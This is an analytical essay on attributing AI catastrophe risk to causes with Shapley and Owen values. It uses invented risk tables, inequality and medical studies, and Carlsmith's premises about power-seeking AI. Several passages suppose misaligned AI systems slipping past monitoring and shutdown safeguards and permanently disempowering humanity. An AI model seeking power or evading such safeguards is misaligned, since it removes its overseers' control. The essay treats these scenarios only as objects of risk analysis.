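(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

Suppose we put all four categories on one list of causes. The 3 points for pandemics caused by companies disappear if we remove either companies or pandemics, so they form an interaction term, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two. The same applies to the other three cells. Each category therefore gets half of its total: 2 points for companies, 3 for states, 1.5 for cyberattacks and 3.5 for pandemics. Actors together get 5 points, and routes together get 5. Changing the numbers in the four cells would not change these results as long as the row and column totals stayed the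 same.

Adding a third classification, such as the decade of the catastrophe, would cut every share to a third of the category's total. Even a classification by day of the week would be assigned a third of the risk, so if catastrophes were equally likely on all seven days, Monday would account for nearly 5% of it.

That figure is absurd for a reason that also applies to more plausible categories. Removing Monday here means crossing out the catastrophes that happen on Mondays. If Mondays didn't exist, those catastrophes would happen on another day, so a correct risk table would show no reduction, and Monday would get zero under the null player axiom. Crossing out every catastrophe caused by companies similarly ignores what would happen without them. If companies stopped building dangerous systems, states might build some of them instead, in which case the risk would fall by less than 4 points.

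Published lists of AI risks rarely contain two complete classifications, but many contain parts of several. If the list names companies, states and pandemics but not cyberattacks, companies get 2.5 points, states 4 and pandemics 3.5. Pandemics appear more important than companies, although omitting cyberattacks raised the shares of both companies and states and did not change the pandemic share. The analyst can avoid this distortion by classifying the risk only once, or by publishing the four-cell table, which fully shows how the two classifications overlap.

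## Grouping causes into categories: the Owen value

Shorrocks considered it the one major drawback of his procedure that a factor's share depends on how the analyst divides up the other factors. The problem with overlapping classifications is an extreme case of this.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if an AI system is misaligned and the company's safeguards fail. The Shapley value gives each cause half of the risk. A second analyst divides the safeguards into monitoring, which should detect dangerous behaviour, and a shutdown mechanism, which should stop it. The catastrophe requires both to fail, so the list now has three causes, and each gets a third. Misalignment's share has dropped from 50% to 33%, although the system, the safeguards and the risk have not changed. With ten layers of safeguards that must all fail, misalignment would get 9%. Misalignment's attributable fraction is 100%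 on every list, because removing misalignment always prevents the catastrophe.

Splitting a cause can also raise the shares of the others. If the catastrophe requires misalignment and the failure of either of two safeguards, misalignment gets half when we list the safeguard failures as one cause and two-thirds when we list them separately, because either failure can then substitute for the other but misalignment is still necessary.

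No rule can solve this problem for every risk table if its shares add up to the total and it treats interchangeable causes equally. When the catastrophe needs all the listed causes, such a rule must give misalignment half the total on the first list and a third on the second.

### Merging and splitting sources of income

*Inequality decomposition values* (Chantreuil and Trannoy, 2011) gives an example with three people who receive wages, capital income and social allowances. Wages account for about 24% of the inequality among them. If the analyst merges capital income and allowances into one source, wages account for about 45%, although nobody's income has changed.

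Sastre and Trannoy found the same effect in their British data when they divided non-transfer income in several ways. The table shows the share of inequality they attributed to transfers, such as pensions and benefits, under both of their definitions of removing a source.

| Other sources on the list | Transfers' share if removed sources vanish | Transfers' share if removed sources are equalised |
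|---|---|---|
| Market income | 47.2% | 5.5% |
| Earnings, capital income | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Wages, self-employment income, capital income | −2.5% | 4.1% |

In the middle column, transfers go from causing almost half of British inequality to slightly reducing it, only because of how finely the analyst divides the rest. The last column shows the stability that helped persuade them to prefer equalising.

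Shorrocks had tried to rule out this dependence in 1982. He listed six conditions for dividing inequality, one of which requires that a source's contribution not depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes. Chantreuil and Trannoy explain that only one rule meets all six. It sets each source's share equal to its covariance with total income, divided by the variance of total income.

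Under this rule, a source gets the same percentage whichever index of inequality the analyst uses. Chantreuil and Trannoy object because they think a share should reflect differences between indices. In one of their examples, two sources have the same average and differ only in how they divide money between the two richest of ten people. The more unequal source accounts for 52% of the inequality under the Gini index and about 58% under the variance, which is more sensitive to differences at the top. (They print 59.9% for the variance, but the incomes they list give 58%.)

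Shorrocks's rule wouldn't help with catastrophes in any case. When the outcome is the variance, all the interactions are between pairs of sources, so splitting one source doesn't change the others' shares. But a catastrophe that needs misalignment and two failed safeguards involves an interaction among three causes.

### Owen's two stages

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a partial remedy in 1977, designed for players who agree beforehand to act as a bloc. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) mentions cartels, trading blocs and political parties as examples. The Owen value applies Shapley's formula twice, first to the groups and then to the members of each group.

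In the invented AI example, suppose the analyst puts misalignment (M) and misuse (U) in one group and leaves competitive pressure (R) by itself. The first stage treats M and U as a single cause. Together they add 4 points of risk if they come before R and 10 if they come after it, an average of 7. R adds 0 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 3.

The second stage divides the 7 points between M and U. Owen's method uses what the group would have received in the first stage if some of its members had been missing. With only M, the group would have added 3 points before R or 7 after it, an average of 5. With only U, it would have added 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. Shapley's formula then averages what M adds on its own, 5, and what it adds once U is present, 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. M therefore gets 5.25 points and U gets the remaining 1.75.

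We get the same figures by averaging over only the removal orders in which M and U are next to each other. This excludes M, R, U and U, R, M. In the other four, misalignment accounts for 8, 7, 3 and 3 points, an average of 5.25.

This calculation also needs fewer entries from the risk table, because it never combines part of one group with part of another. For nine causes in three groups of three, it uses 80 entries instead of 512.

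He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give a formula that uses interaction terms:

Owen value of i = the sum, over all sets T that contain i, of [interaction term of T] / [(number of groups with a cause in T) × (number of causes in T from i's group)]

The Owen value first splits each term equally among the groups its causes belong to, then splits each group's part equally among the group's causes in that term. The Shapley value instead splits each term equally among all its causes. The two values are the same if every cause is in its own group or if all the causes are in one group.

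### How the choice of groups changes the shares

For the catastrophe that needs misalignment and two failed safeguards, the formula gives the following shares.

| How the analyst lists the causes | Misalignment | Failed monitoring | Failed shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate causes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Monitoring and shutdown grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Misalignment and monitoring grouped | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

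Grouping the safeguards restores misalignment's original share of a half, and dividing the safeguards into ten layers would not change it. Chantreuil and Trannoy consider this property an advantage of the Owen value. They also acknowledge that a cause's share still depends on how finely the analyst divides its own group. If failed monitoring turned out to consist of two failures, both necessary, failed shutdown's share would drop from a quarter to a sixth.

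The last row of the table is harder to accept. An analyst might group misalignment with monitoring because the same research team works on both. Misalignment would then get half as much of the risk as failed shutdown, even though all three rows describe the same risk table, in which the three causes are interchangeable.

Owen's conditions don't determine which groups to use. They are the conditions for the Shapley value, except that symmetry applies separately to causes within a group and to whole groups. Owen and colleagues show that a weaker requirement, combined with other conditions, can replace symmetry between groups. In one version, two groups must get equal totals if no member of either group adds anything unless every member of the other is present. Misalignment and the pair of safeguards meet this condition, so even the weaker requirement gives each group half. Someone who thinks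 that two failures deserve more of the blame than one would have to reject that requirement.

Such a person could weight the groups by size. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga examine two rules that do this. In the safeguards example, both rules give the pair of safeguards two-thirds and misalignment one-third. But these are the same shares as when the three causes are listed separately, so misalignment's share would again depend on how many safeguards the analyst counts.

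The motive for weighting was the Harsanyi paradox. If a profit requires all three players, two who form a group under Owen's rule get a quarter each instead of a third. When the shares divide a bill, this gives players a reason to group together, because it lowers what they owe. If one contractor ran the monitoring, another ran the shutdown mechanism and a third trained the model, the first two would each save a twelfth of the total by persuading a court to treat "safeguards" as one category, and the third would pay the difference.

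### When grouping makes no difference

The choice of groups matters much less in the three-cause AI example.

| Grouping | M | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 5.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| M with U | 5.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| M with R | 5.25 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| U with R | 5.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

Grouping the causes changes no share by more than 0.17 points. Only one point of the risk requires all three causes, and the cause outside the group gets half of that point instead of a third. The rest of the risk comes from single causes and pairs. Grouping doesn't change how the formula divides this part, because two causes split their joint term equally whether or not they belong to the same group.

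Shorrocks pointed out that grouping makes no difference when the groups are separable. In the simplest case, what each cause adds to the risk doesn't depend on causes outside its group. The formula shows that the Owen and Shapley values also agree under a weaker condition, which is that every interaction between groups includes the same number of causes from each group involved.

Strict separability is unlikely when an amplifier such as competitive pressure increases the risk from causes in every category. But grouping doesn't distort the causes' shares if competitive pressure amplifies one hazard at a time, as it mostly does in the example. The choice of groups matters when catastrophes require long chains of failures, as accidents in well-defended systems tend to.

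### Marginality against consistency

Chantreuil and Trannoy trace these difficulties to a conflict between marginality, which defines a factor's contribution as the effect of removing it, and consistency, which requires the contributions to add up to the whole. Attributable fractions satisfy marginality but not consistency.

To reconcile the aims, Chantreuil and Trannoy use an idea from the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. They replace the outcome with another quantity, the potential, chosen so that the effects of removing each factor from it add up to the outcome. Exactly one function has this property for every set of factors, and the effect of removing a factor is then that factor's Shapley value.

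The potential of a risk table is the sum of its interaction terms, each divided by the number of causes in it. In the AI example, the potential is 3 + 1 + 4/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 6.83 points when all three causes are present. It is 1.5 without misalignment, 5 without misuse and 4 without competitive pressure. Removing a cause lowers the potential by that cause's Shapley value: 5.33 points for misalignment, 1.83 for misuse and 2.83 for competitive pressure.

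A Shapley value is therefore the effect of removing a cause on the potential, not on the risk. Nobody could observe the 6.83 points, even with perfect knowledge of how AI catastrophes happen. The potential makes the mathematics neater but gives policymakers no new reason to care about the shares.

The safeguards example shows that the Owen value can't be derived from a single potential in the same way for every risk table, although Chantreuil and Trannoy state that it can. Removing any one of the three causes leaves no risk, and therefore no potential, so each removal would lower the potential by the same amount and all three causes would have to get equal shares. The Owen value gives them a half, a quarter and a quarter.

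### Two ways to divide a group's share

Sastre and Trannoy compared the Owen value with an alternative they call the Nested Shapley, which gives each group the same total but divides it differently among the members. The method first applies Shapley's formula to the group's members as if no other group existed. It then splits the difference between the group's total and the sum of these shares equally among the members.

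They prefer the Nested Shapley because the Owen value depends on combinations with doubtful economic meaning. Computing the contribution of earnings, for example, requires the inequality of earnings and transfers together, without capital income. The Nested Shapley uses only whole groups and combinations within one group.

The table shows their results for Britain when removed sources are equalised. They grouped earnings and capital income as market income, and grouped replacement transfers, such as state pensions and unemployment benefits, with other transfers.

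| Source | Shapley value without groups | Owen value | Nested Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 83.1% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| Capital income | 11.4% | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| Replacement transfers | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Other transfers | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The Owen value matches the ungrouped Shapley value to the last digit shown, so any interactions that would make the grouping matter must be small or cancel out. The Nested Shapley halves capital income's share. In the American data, it gives capital income 1.1%, compared with 9.5% under the Owen value. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of method, and very little from the decision to use groups.

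The Nested Shapley looks worse when applied to the AI example.

| Grouping | M | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with U | 4.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| M with R | 5.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| U with R | 5.50 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

Competitive pressure's share now varies between 1.75 and 3 points, and misuse gets a larger share than competitive pressure when the two are in the same group. The method ignores how strongly each member of a group interacts with causes outside the group. When misalignment and misuse are grouped, for instance, they split the group's extra 3 points equally, although competitive pressure adds far more risk to misalignment than to misuse.

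It can even assign risk to a cause that has no effect. If we group competitive pressure with the colour of the company's logo, each gets 1.42 points. This violates the null player axiom, which the Owen value satisfies. Combinations such as earnings and transfers may be hard to interpret, but a world with misalignment and competitive pressure and without misuse is no harder to interpret than the other worlds in the risk table. Leaving that world out discards the information that shows what an amplifier does.

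### No natural tree

Both methods require the analyst to arrange the causes in a tree, with categories as branches. Sastre and Trannoy looked for the right tree for household income and concluded that none exists. State pensions and unemployment benefits are public transfers, so they could be grouped with other benefits. They also depend on what people earned and paid in while working, so they could count as delayed wages. Private pensions could be grouped either with state pensions and unemployment benefits or with capital income.

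Sastre and Trannoy calculated Nested Shapley contributions for ten income sources under three plausible trees. Replacement transfers accounted for 3.8% of inequality when grouped with other transfers and −1.8% when treated as income linked to work. The contribution of private pensions varied between 4.9% and 7.6%, while the contributions of different types of earnings hardly changed. Sastre and Trannoy describe the volatility as moderate but note that it is large for sources that provide only a small part of people's income.

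Adding a level at the top of the tree can matter more. When Sastre and Trannoy first divided net income into gross income and taxes, the share of transfers in Britain went from 5.5% to −10.3%. Part of the change is legitimate, because the calculation now divides the inequality of income after tax. But they show that the new level also adds the same constant to the absolute contribution of every branch just below gross income. Here the constant was negative and large enough to reverse the sign of the small contribution from transfers. They found this property inappropriate for studying inequality.

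### What AI risk taxonomies would decide

An analyst could use the categories in existing lists of AI risks as groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has four: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

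For the three causes in the running example, the two taxonomies give the same Owen values. Misuse belongs under malicious use in both. Misalignment belongs under malfunctions in one and rogue AIs in the other, and competitive pressure could go under systemic risks or AI race. Each cause has its own category in both taxonomies, so the Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values.

The two taxonomies give different results if we add careless safety practices as a fourth cause. Suppose some catastrophes need a misaligned system, competitive pressure and a careless company. The four-part taxonomy has a separate category for each of these. The three-part taxonomy has no obvious place for carelessness, so an analyst could put it under systemic risks or under malfunctions.

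| Taxonomy | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Careless practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three categories, carelessness under systemic risks | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three categories, carelessness under malfunctions | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Competitive pressure therefore receives 25%, 33% or 50% of the risk from these catastrophes, depending on how the causes are grouped and regardless of how likely the catastrophes are. We would still need evidence to estimate how many percentage points of risk they represent, and how much other risk comes from single causes and pairs. But evidence about AI could not change the fractions in the table, because they follow from the headings and the assumption that all three causes are necessary. A catastrophe that needed something from every category would be split into thirds under the first taxonomy and quarters under the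 second.

Splitting a category into separate routes to catastrophe does not change the other causes' shares. If a taxonomy divides misuse into cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and no catastrophe needs both, competitive pressure still gets half of the risk it creates jointly with each. The other causes' shares do change when a taxonomy splits one accident into stages that must all go wrong. Lists of safety failures often split accidents this way, since engineers have good reasons to describe each layer of defence separately.

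Grouping causes makes sense when the groups match a decision made in two stages. If a government divides a safety budget among ministries and each ministry then divides its share among programmes, the Owen value has the right structure for the accounts, though the result will depend on which programmes belong to which ministry. A study of where the risk comes from has no such reason to prefer one grouping. It could report the interactions between causes directly, and *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* (2022) proposes ways to include interactions when income sources are nested within categories.

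If readers still want one number per cause, the analyst can calculate it under several reasonable groupings and publish the range. For competitive pressure in the three-cause example, the range is 2.75 to 3 points, so the choice of grouping matters little. For failed shutdown in the safeguards example, the range is a quarter to a half of the whole risk, so a single figure would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of categories.

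## Estimating the risk for every combination of causes

All of these methods assume a completed risk table. The table doubles in size with each added cause, from eight entries for three causes to 16.8 million for 24. Every entry except the one for the actual world describes a world that nobody has observed.

Sampling the removal orders at random reduces the number of entries an analyst needs, but only when there are many causes. An order of 24 causes passes through 23 intermediate sets, so 1,000 random orders need at most 23,000 of the 16.8 million entries. With ten causes, there are only 1,022 intermediate sets, and 1,000 orders pass through them a total of 9,000 times, so the analyst might as well calculate the whole table.

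Sampling error is usually the smallest problem. In the invented AI example, the contribution of competitive pressure has a standard deviation of 2.6 points across orders, so 1,000 random orders would give its Shapley value with a standard error of about 0.08 points. Sampling more orders would reduce that error further, but it would not correct a wrong risk estimate for a combination of causes.

### Simulating removals from a fitted model

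Epidemiologists fill in the table with a statistical model of how the disease arises. Ferguson and O'Connell describe software for this in *graphPAF*. The software simulates removing risk factors, as in the stroke study, and each group of factors removed gives one entry in the table.

For a single risk factor, Ferguson and O’Connell list three conditions for an unbiased estimate. "Removing" the risk factor must have an unambiguous meaning. The researchers must have measured enough other characteristics that exposure to the risk factor is as good as random among people who share them all. And the model that predicts disease from these variables must have the right form.

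A study of stroke can at least try to meet these conditions, because it has data on thousands of people. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to fit a model to. Incident records might show how often hurried companies release unsafe systems, but they can't show how often an unsafe release ends in catastrophe.

Ferguson and O'Connell also warn that one event can pre-empt another. If a risk factor for a disease also kills people early in other ways, removing it can leave more people alive to develop the disease. Its attributable fraction can then be negative even though it causes the disease. The same could happen in a model of AI risk that counted only takeovers by misaligned systems. Preventing misuse would leave more futures in which civilisation lasts long enough for a takeover, so misuse would appear to reduce the risk. An analyst can avoid this by counting every kind of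 catastrophe as the outcome.

### Filling 128 entries from a trial with two groups

In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) completed a table of 128 entries, one for each situation, with data from only two of the situations. The LEADER trial randomly assigned 9,340 people with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo and followed them for up to five years. Over 54 months, the drug added an average of 0.36 months to patients' lives. Deng and colleagues wanted to know where that gain came from.

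A patient in the trial could have a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack, a microvascular event such as kidney disease, both in either order, or neither before dying. This gives seven possible steps, for example from no event to a first cardiovascular event, or from a microvascular event to death. For each step, the analyst can use the rate among patients on liraglutide or the rate among patients on the placebo, which makes 128 combinations. Only two of these occurred in the trial, the one with all the liraglutide rates and the one with all the placebo rates. Deng and colleagues calculated what would happen under the other 126.

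Randomisation accounts for initial differences between the groups, but the calculation needs further assumptions. Patients who drop out must be no more likely to have the next event than similar patients who stay. Any medical history that a mixture of rates can produce must also be possible in the group that supplies the next rate. The fitted models also restrict how the drug can change each rate.

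The step from no event to a first cardiovascular event has a Shapley value of 0.35 months, nearly the whole gain. Averaging hardly changes the result because switching that step to the liraglutide rate gains 0.36 months if the other steps stay at placebo rates and 0.35 months if they are at liraglutide rates.

Deng and colleagues also divided the same gain among whole paths to death.

| Events before death | Months gained by switching this path alone | Shapley value in months |
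|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Cardiovascular | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Microvascular | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Cardiovascular, then microvascular | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Microvascular, then cardiovascular | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The separate effects add up to more than twice the total effect because two of the paths begin with the same step, to a first cardiovascular event. Switching either path switches that step, so the Shapley value splits the credit for it. The path that runs only through a cardiovascular event receives half of its separate effect.

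Deng and colleagues say that a mixture of rates is a hypothetical pattern of events, not an intervention on a biological mechanism, so even with a large randomised trial, the 126 calculated entries don't describe anything a doctor could do. One reason is that patients who have avoided a heart attack on liraglutide may differ in unmeasured ways from those who have avoided one on the placebo, and the rates reflect any such differences. To test how much this matters, they added an unmeasured frailty that raises all of a patient's rates together. Varying its strength changed the effects by no more than 0.03 months.

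The trial recorded 828 deaths and included both people who received the drug and people who didn't. A study of AI catastrophe would have neither advantage, because there is only one world to observe and no such catastrophe has occurred in it.

### Rerunning a simulated society

Researchers can restart a simulation, change one thing and see what happens. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, using three simulations in which language models play the inhabitants. They tested five models, including versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

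| Simulation | Agents | Average steps per run | Safe action | Measure of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 33.8 | work and consume at a rate of 80% | unpredictability of inflation |
| Stock market | 10 | 27.2 | keep current holdings | unpredictability of market returns |
| Social network | 20 | 20.6 | neither post nor react | variance of the agents' beliefs |

Experts set a threshold for each measure, and an extreme event occurs when the measure first exceeds it. The causes are the individual actions, one for each agent at each step. Removing an action means replacing it with the safe action and rerunning the simulation. The program defines the safe action, which settles the choice of reference level. The total to be divided is the difference in risk between the actual run and a run in which every action is safe.

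An average run of the economy has about 338 actions, so its risk table has 2^338 entries, a number with 102 digits. Tang and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 random orders, which takes about 338,000 reruns. To check the accuracy of sampling, they shrank two of the simulations to four agents and five steps, which leaves 20 actions and about a million entries, few enough for an exact calculation. They compared the sampled and exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. It averaged at least 0.99 for every model with 1,000 orders, but was as low as 0.66 with ten. The full runs have 14 to 21 times as many actions as the small ones, so the check doesn't show how accurate the full runs' scores are.

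They then tested whether the scores identify dangerous actions. They replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions in each run with safe ones, measured how far the risk fell, and compared the result with four other scoring methods, such as random scores or a language model's rating of each action. The Shapley scores produced the largest fall in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the stock market run by Claude-3-Haiku, replacing ten actions lowered the risk by 78%.

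The method sometimes failed. In the economy run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions the method scored as most dangerous raised the risk by 32% on average, although the other methods did even worse. This can happen even if the scores are perfectly accurate, because the test starts from the actual run, with all the other actions in place, while a Shapley value averages over many runs in which the other actions are mostly or partly safe. The test therefore measures the actions' joint attributable fraction, which can be low even when their Shapley values are high.

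Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is a Gini index of the agents' contributions, which averaged between 0.33 and 0.61 depending on the simulation and model. This evidence seems too weak to support the conclusion, since the index would be 0.5 if half of the agents shared all the risk equally.

The reruns also leave out how agents would respond. When the program replaces one action, it updates prices and opinions but replays the other actions unchanged. An agent that sold its shares because a neighbour sold will still sell after the neighbour's sale is removed. This resembles the mistake of removing competitive pressure while holding misalignment at its present level, and it could matter a great deal for AI catastrophes, where companies and governments watch each other closely.

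These entries also measure how severe one particular run became, and the analysis covers only runs in which an extreme event occurred. The AI risk table needs probabilities, so each combination of causes would have to be run many times, which is feasible. With 10,000 runs per entry, a risk of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the table for three causes would take 80,000 runs. But the programmers would have to decide what a misaligned system can do and how often people stop it. Unstable inflation among ten simulated workers provides little evidence about either, so the entries would mostly reflect the programmers' assumptions.

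### Expert judgment and models of AI risk

Numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe therefore have to rely on judgment. Models of AI risk can help to organise that judgment, but many don't try to quantify anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, traces step-by-step routes to harm for six kinds of risk but doesn't try to quantify them. One route begins with an AI model that can help make biological weapons, continues with the release of a pathogen and ends in mass deaths.

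A map of this kind can fill in some entries, although it gives no percentages. If every route to catastrophe that involves competitive pressure also requires a misaligned system or a malicious user, the entry for competitive pressure alone is zero. The map can also show which interaction terms to expect. These inferences hold only if the map includes every route, and nobody can be sure that it does.

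Published probabilities fill few of the table's entries. An overall estimate of the risk from AI gives only the bottom row. Saeri and colleagues' figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities doesn't belong in any row, because it is the probability of one kind of harm when all the other risks are present. It is not the risk in a world with only dangerous capabilities, or in a world without them. Toby Ord provides two entries of the right form for war between great powers. He guesses that existential risk is about 17% in the actual world and would be about 15% without such wars. But these are one person's guesses, and they cover all existential risks, not just those from AI.

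An analyst could ask a panel for the missing entries directly, but would need to word the question carefully. If asked "How likely is a catastrophe if there is no AI race?", respondents may imagine the kind of world that has no race. Such a world probably has wiser governments and friendlier relations between countries, which would also lower the risk from misuse. To fill in the risk table, the analyst needs to ask how likely a catastrophe would be if competitive pressure were mild and everything that doesn't depend on it stayed the same.

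Worlds that keep most of today's causes are the easiest to imagine, so a panel might agree to estimate only today's risk and the risk after removing each cause on its own. For ten causes, that is 11 estimates. If the risk is zero without any of the causes, 12 of the 1,024 combinations have a value and 1,012 are still blank.

### Bounds for the missing entries

*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) shows how to find the range of a cause's possible share when some entries in the table are missing. The share is a Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of the entries. If the analyst can state limits on the missing entries, a computer can search within those limits for the values that make the share as large or as small as possible.

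Kwon and colleagues apply this to an economic model of Colombia in which the cost of firing workers, tariffs on imports and the cost of shipping goods abroad all fell. The economists who built the model had published results for six of the eight combinations of these changes. Together, the three changes raised the share of revenue from exports by 150%. Kwon and colleagues assume that each missing pair of changes raised it at least as much as either change alone and no more than all three. Under this assumption, shipping costs are clearly the most important cause, accounting for 98 to 114 of the 150 percentage points, compared with 18 to 43 for tariffs and 1 to 26 for firing costs.

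For real income, the method gives almost no information. Income rose by 12%, but the contribution of tariffs could be anywhere from −48 to +29 percentage points. The range is this wide because the assumptions were much looser in this case, and the only ceiling on the missing entries was an increase of 150%.

In the three-cause AI example, suppose that a panel has estimated today's risk at 10 points and the risk after removing each cause at 2 points without misalignment (M), 7 without misuse (U) and 4 without competitive pressure (R). The risk with no causes is zero, so the only missing entries are those for each cause alone. The Shapley values are then:

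- M: 4.5 + v(M)/3 − v(U)/6 − v(R)/6
- U: 2 + v(U)/3 − v(M)/6 − v(R)/6
- R: 3.5 + v(R)/3 − v(M)/6 − v(U)/6

If adding a cause never lowers the risk, M alone can produce at most the 4 points that M and U produce together, and U alone and R alone can each produce at most the 2 points that U and R produce together.

| Cause | Possible risk from the cause alone | Possible Shapley value | Possible Shapley value if v(R) is known to be 0 |
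|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 to 4 | 3.83 to 5.83 | 4.17 to 5.83 |
| U | 0 to 2 | 1.00 to 2.67 | 1.33 to 2.67 |
| R | 0 to 2 | 2.50 to 4.17 | 2.50 to 3.50 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

In the complete table, misalignment's share of the risk was 2.5 points larger than competitive pressure's. With three entries missing, the difference could be anything from 0 to 3 points. It is 0 if misalignment alone produces no risk and competitive pressure alone produces 2 points.

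Competitive pressure always ranks above misuse, even though their ranges overlap. Subtracting one formula from the other gives a lead of 1.5 + v(R)/2 − v(U)/2, which is at least 0.5 points. The same missing entries affect both shares, so the two can't take their extreme values at the same time. Kwon and colleagues say that tariffs and firing costs are hard to rank because their bounds overlap. Their conclusion is correct for exports, since the difference between the two could be positive or negative, but an analyst should calculate bounds for the difference itself.

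A single entry can settle a ranking. If competitive pressure only amplifies other causes, v(R) is zero, and misalignment's share is larger by at least one point whatever the other two entries are. A panel could decide whether v(R) is zero by debating whether a race can cause a catastrophe without any dangerous system or malicious user, which is easier than estimating a probability.

For readers who want a single set of shares, Kwon and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with the permitted values that bring the shares closest to equal. In the AI example, this gives misalignment 4.08 points, misuse 2.58 and competitive pressure 3.33. The method sets the risk from misalignment alone to 0 and the risk from misuse alone to 2, although the complete table had 3 and 1. It chooses these values to even out the shares, whether or not they are plausible, so reporting the bounds is more honest.

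The ranges also widen quickly as the number of causes grows. Suppose the panel knows only that the risk is 10 points, that removing any one cause alone would halve it, that it is zero without any causes, and that adding a cause never lowers it. With three causes, each Shapley value could be anywhere from 1.67 to 5 points. With ten, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 points, or 5% to 50% of the risk. The range widens because the known fall of 5 points counts only in the orders where the cause is removed first, which are a third of the orders for three causes and a tenth for ten.

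## Dividing an estimate that multiplies premises

People who estimate the risk from AI usually give a single "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some forecasters show how they reached their guess by splitting the catastrophe into premises and multiplying the probabilities. Six premises need only six numbers, whereas a table of the risk under every combination of six causes has 64 entries. Because the multiplied estimate is simpler, people may want to divide the product among the premises and call the results shares of the risk.

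### Six premises from 2021

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. The probability of each premise is conditional on the premises above it being true.

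| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
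| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures no longer reflect Carlsmith's view. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the rise, because even setting the timelines premise to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%. In late 2023, he wrote that other forecasters' lower estimates had moved him somewhat, without giving a new figure.

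He never claimed much precision. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

### An equal sixth for every premise

Suppose we treat the six premises as causes and remove one by making it false. If nobody can build such systems, or nobody wants to, this particular catastrophe can't happen. It also can't happen if any of the other premises is false, so 63 of the 64 entries in the risk table are zero. The whole 5.1% is therefore a single interaction term among all six premises, and the Shapley value splits it into six equal parts of 0.86 percentage points.

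The probabilities don't affect this split. Alignment difficulty, at 40%, gets a sixth of the risk, and so does the catastrophe premise, at 95%. If Carlsmith doubled one of his numbers, the total would double but every premise would still get a sixth.

One of these sixths goes to the catastrophe premise, which is mostly a value judgment rather than an event. The judgment is that losing power permanently and unintentionally would ruin most of what humanity's future could be worth. The premise belongs in the argument, but it is odd to say that it causes a sixth of the risk.

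The shares of 1/6 also depend on how finely Carlsmith divided the argument, as with the layers of safeguards. If we merge disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise at 38%, the product is still 5.1%, but every share changes from 1/6 to 1/5. Carlsmith's appendix has a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Each of those would get a third. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps his premises onto another set of claims.

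### Logarithms and the reasons for doubt

We could instead use certainty as the reference level, so that removing the doubt about a premise means raising its probability to 100%. If all six premises were certain, the estimate would be 100%, so we would divide the fall from 100% to 5.1%.

Logarithms are convenient here because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the six probabilities, so each premise's share is:

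share of premise i = log(probability of premise i) / log(product of all the probabilities)

We can read this as a count of halvings. Going from 100% to 5.1% takes 4.28 halvings, and alignment difficulty, at 40%, accounts for 1.32 of them, or 30.9%.

| Premise | Share if removal makes it false | Share if removal makes it certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 16.7% | 7.5% |
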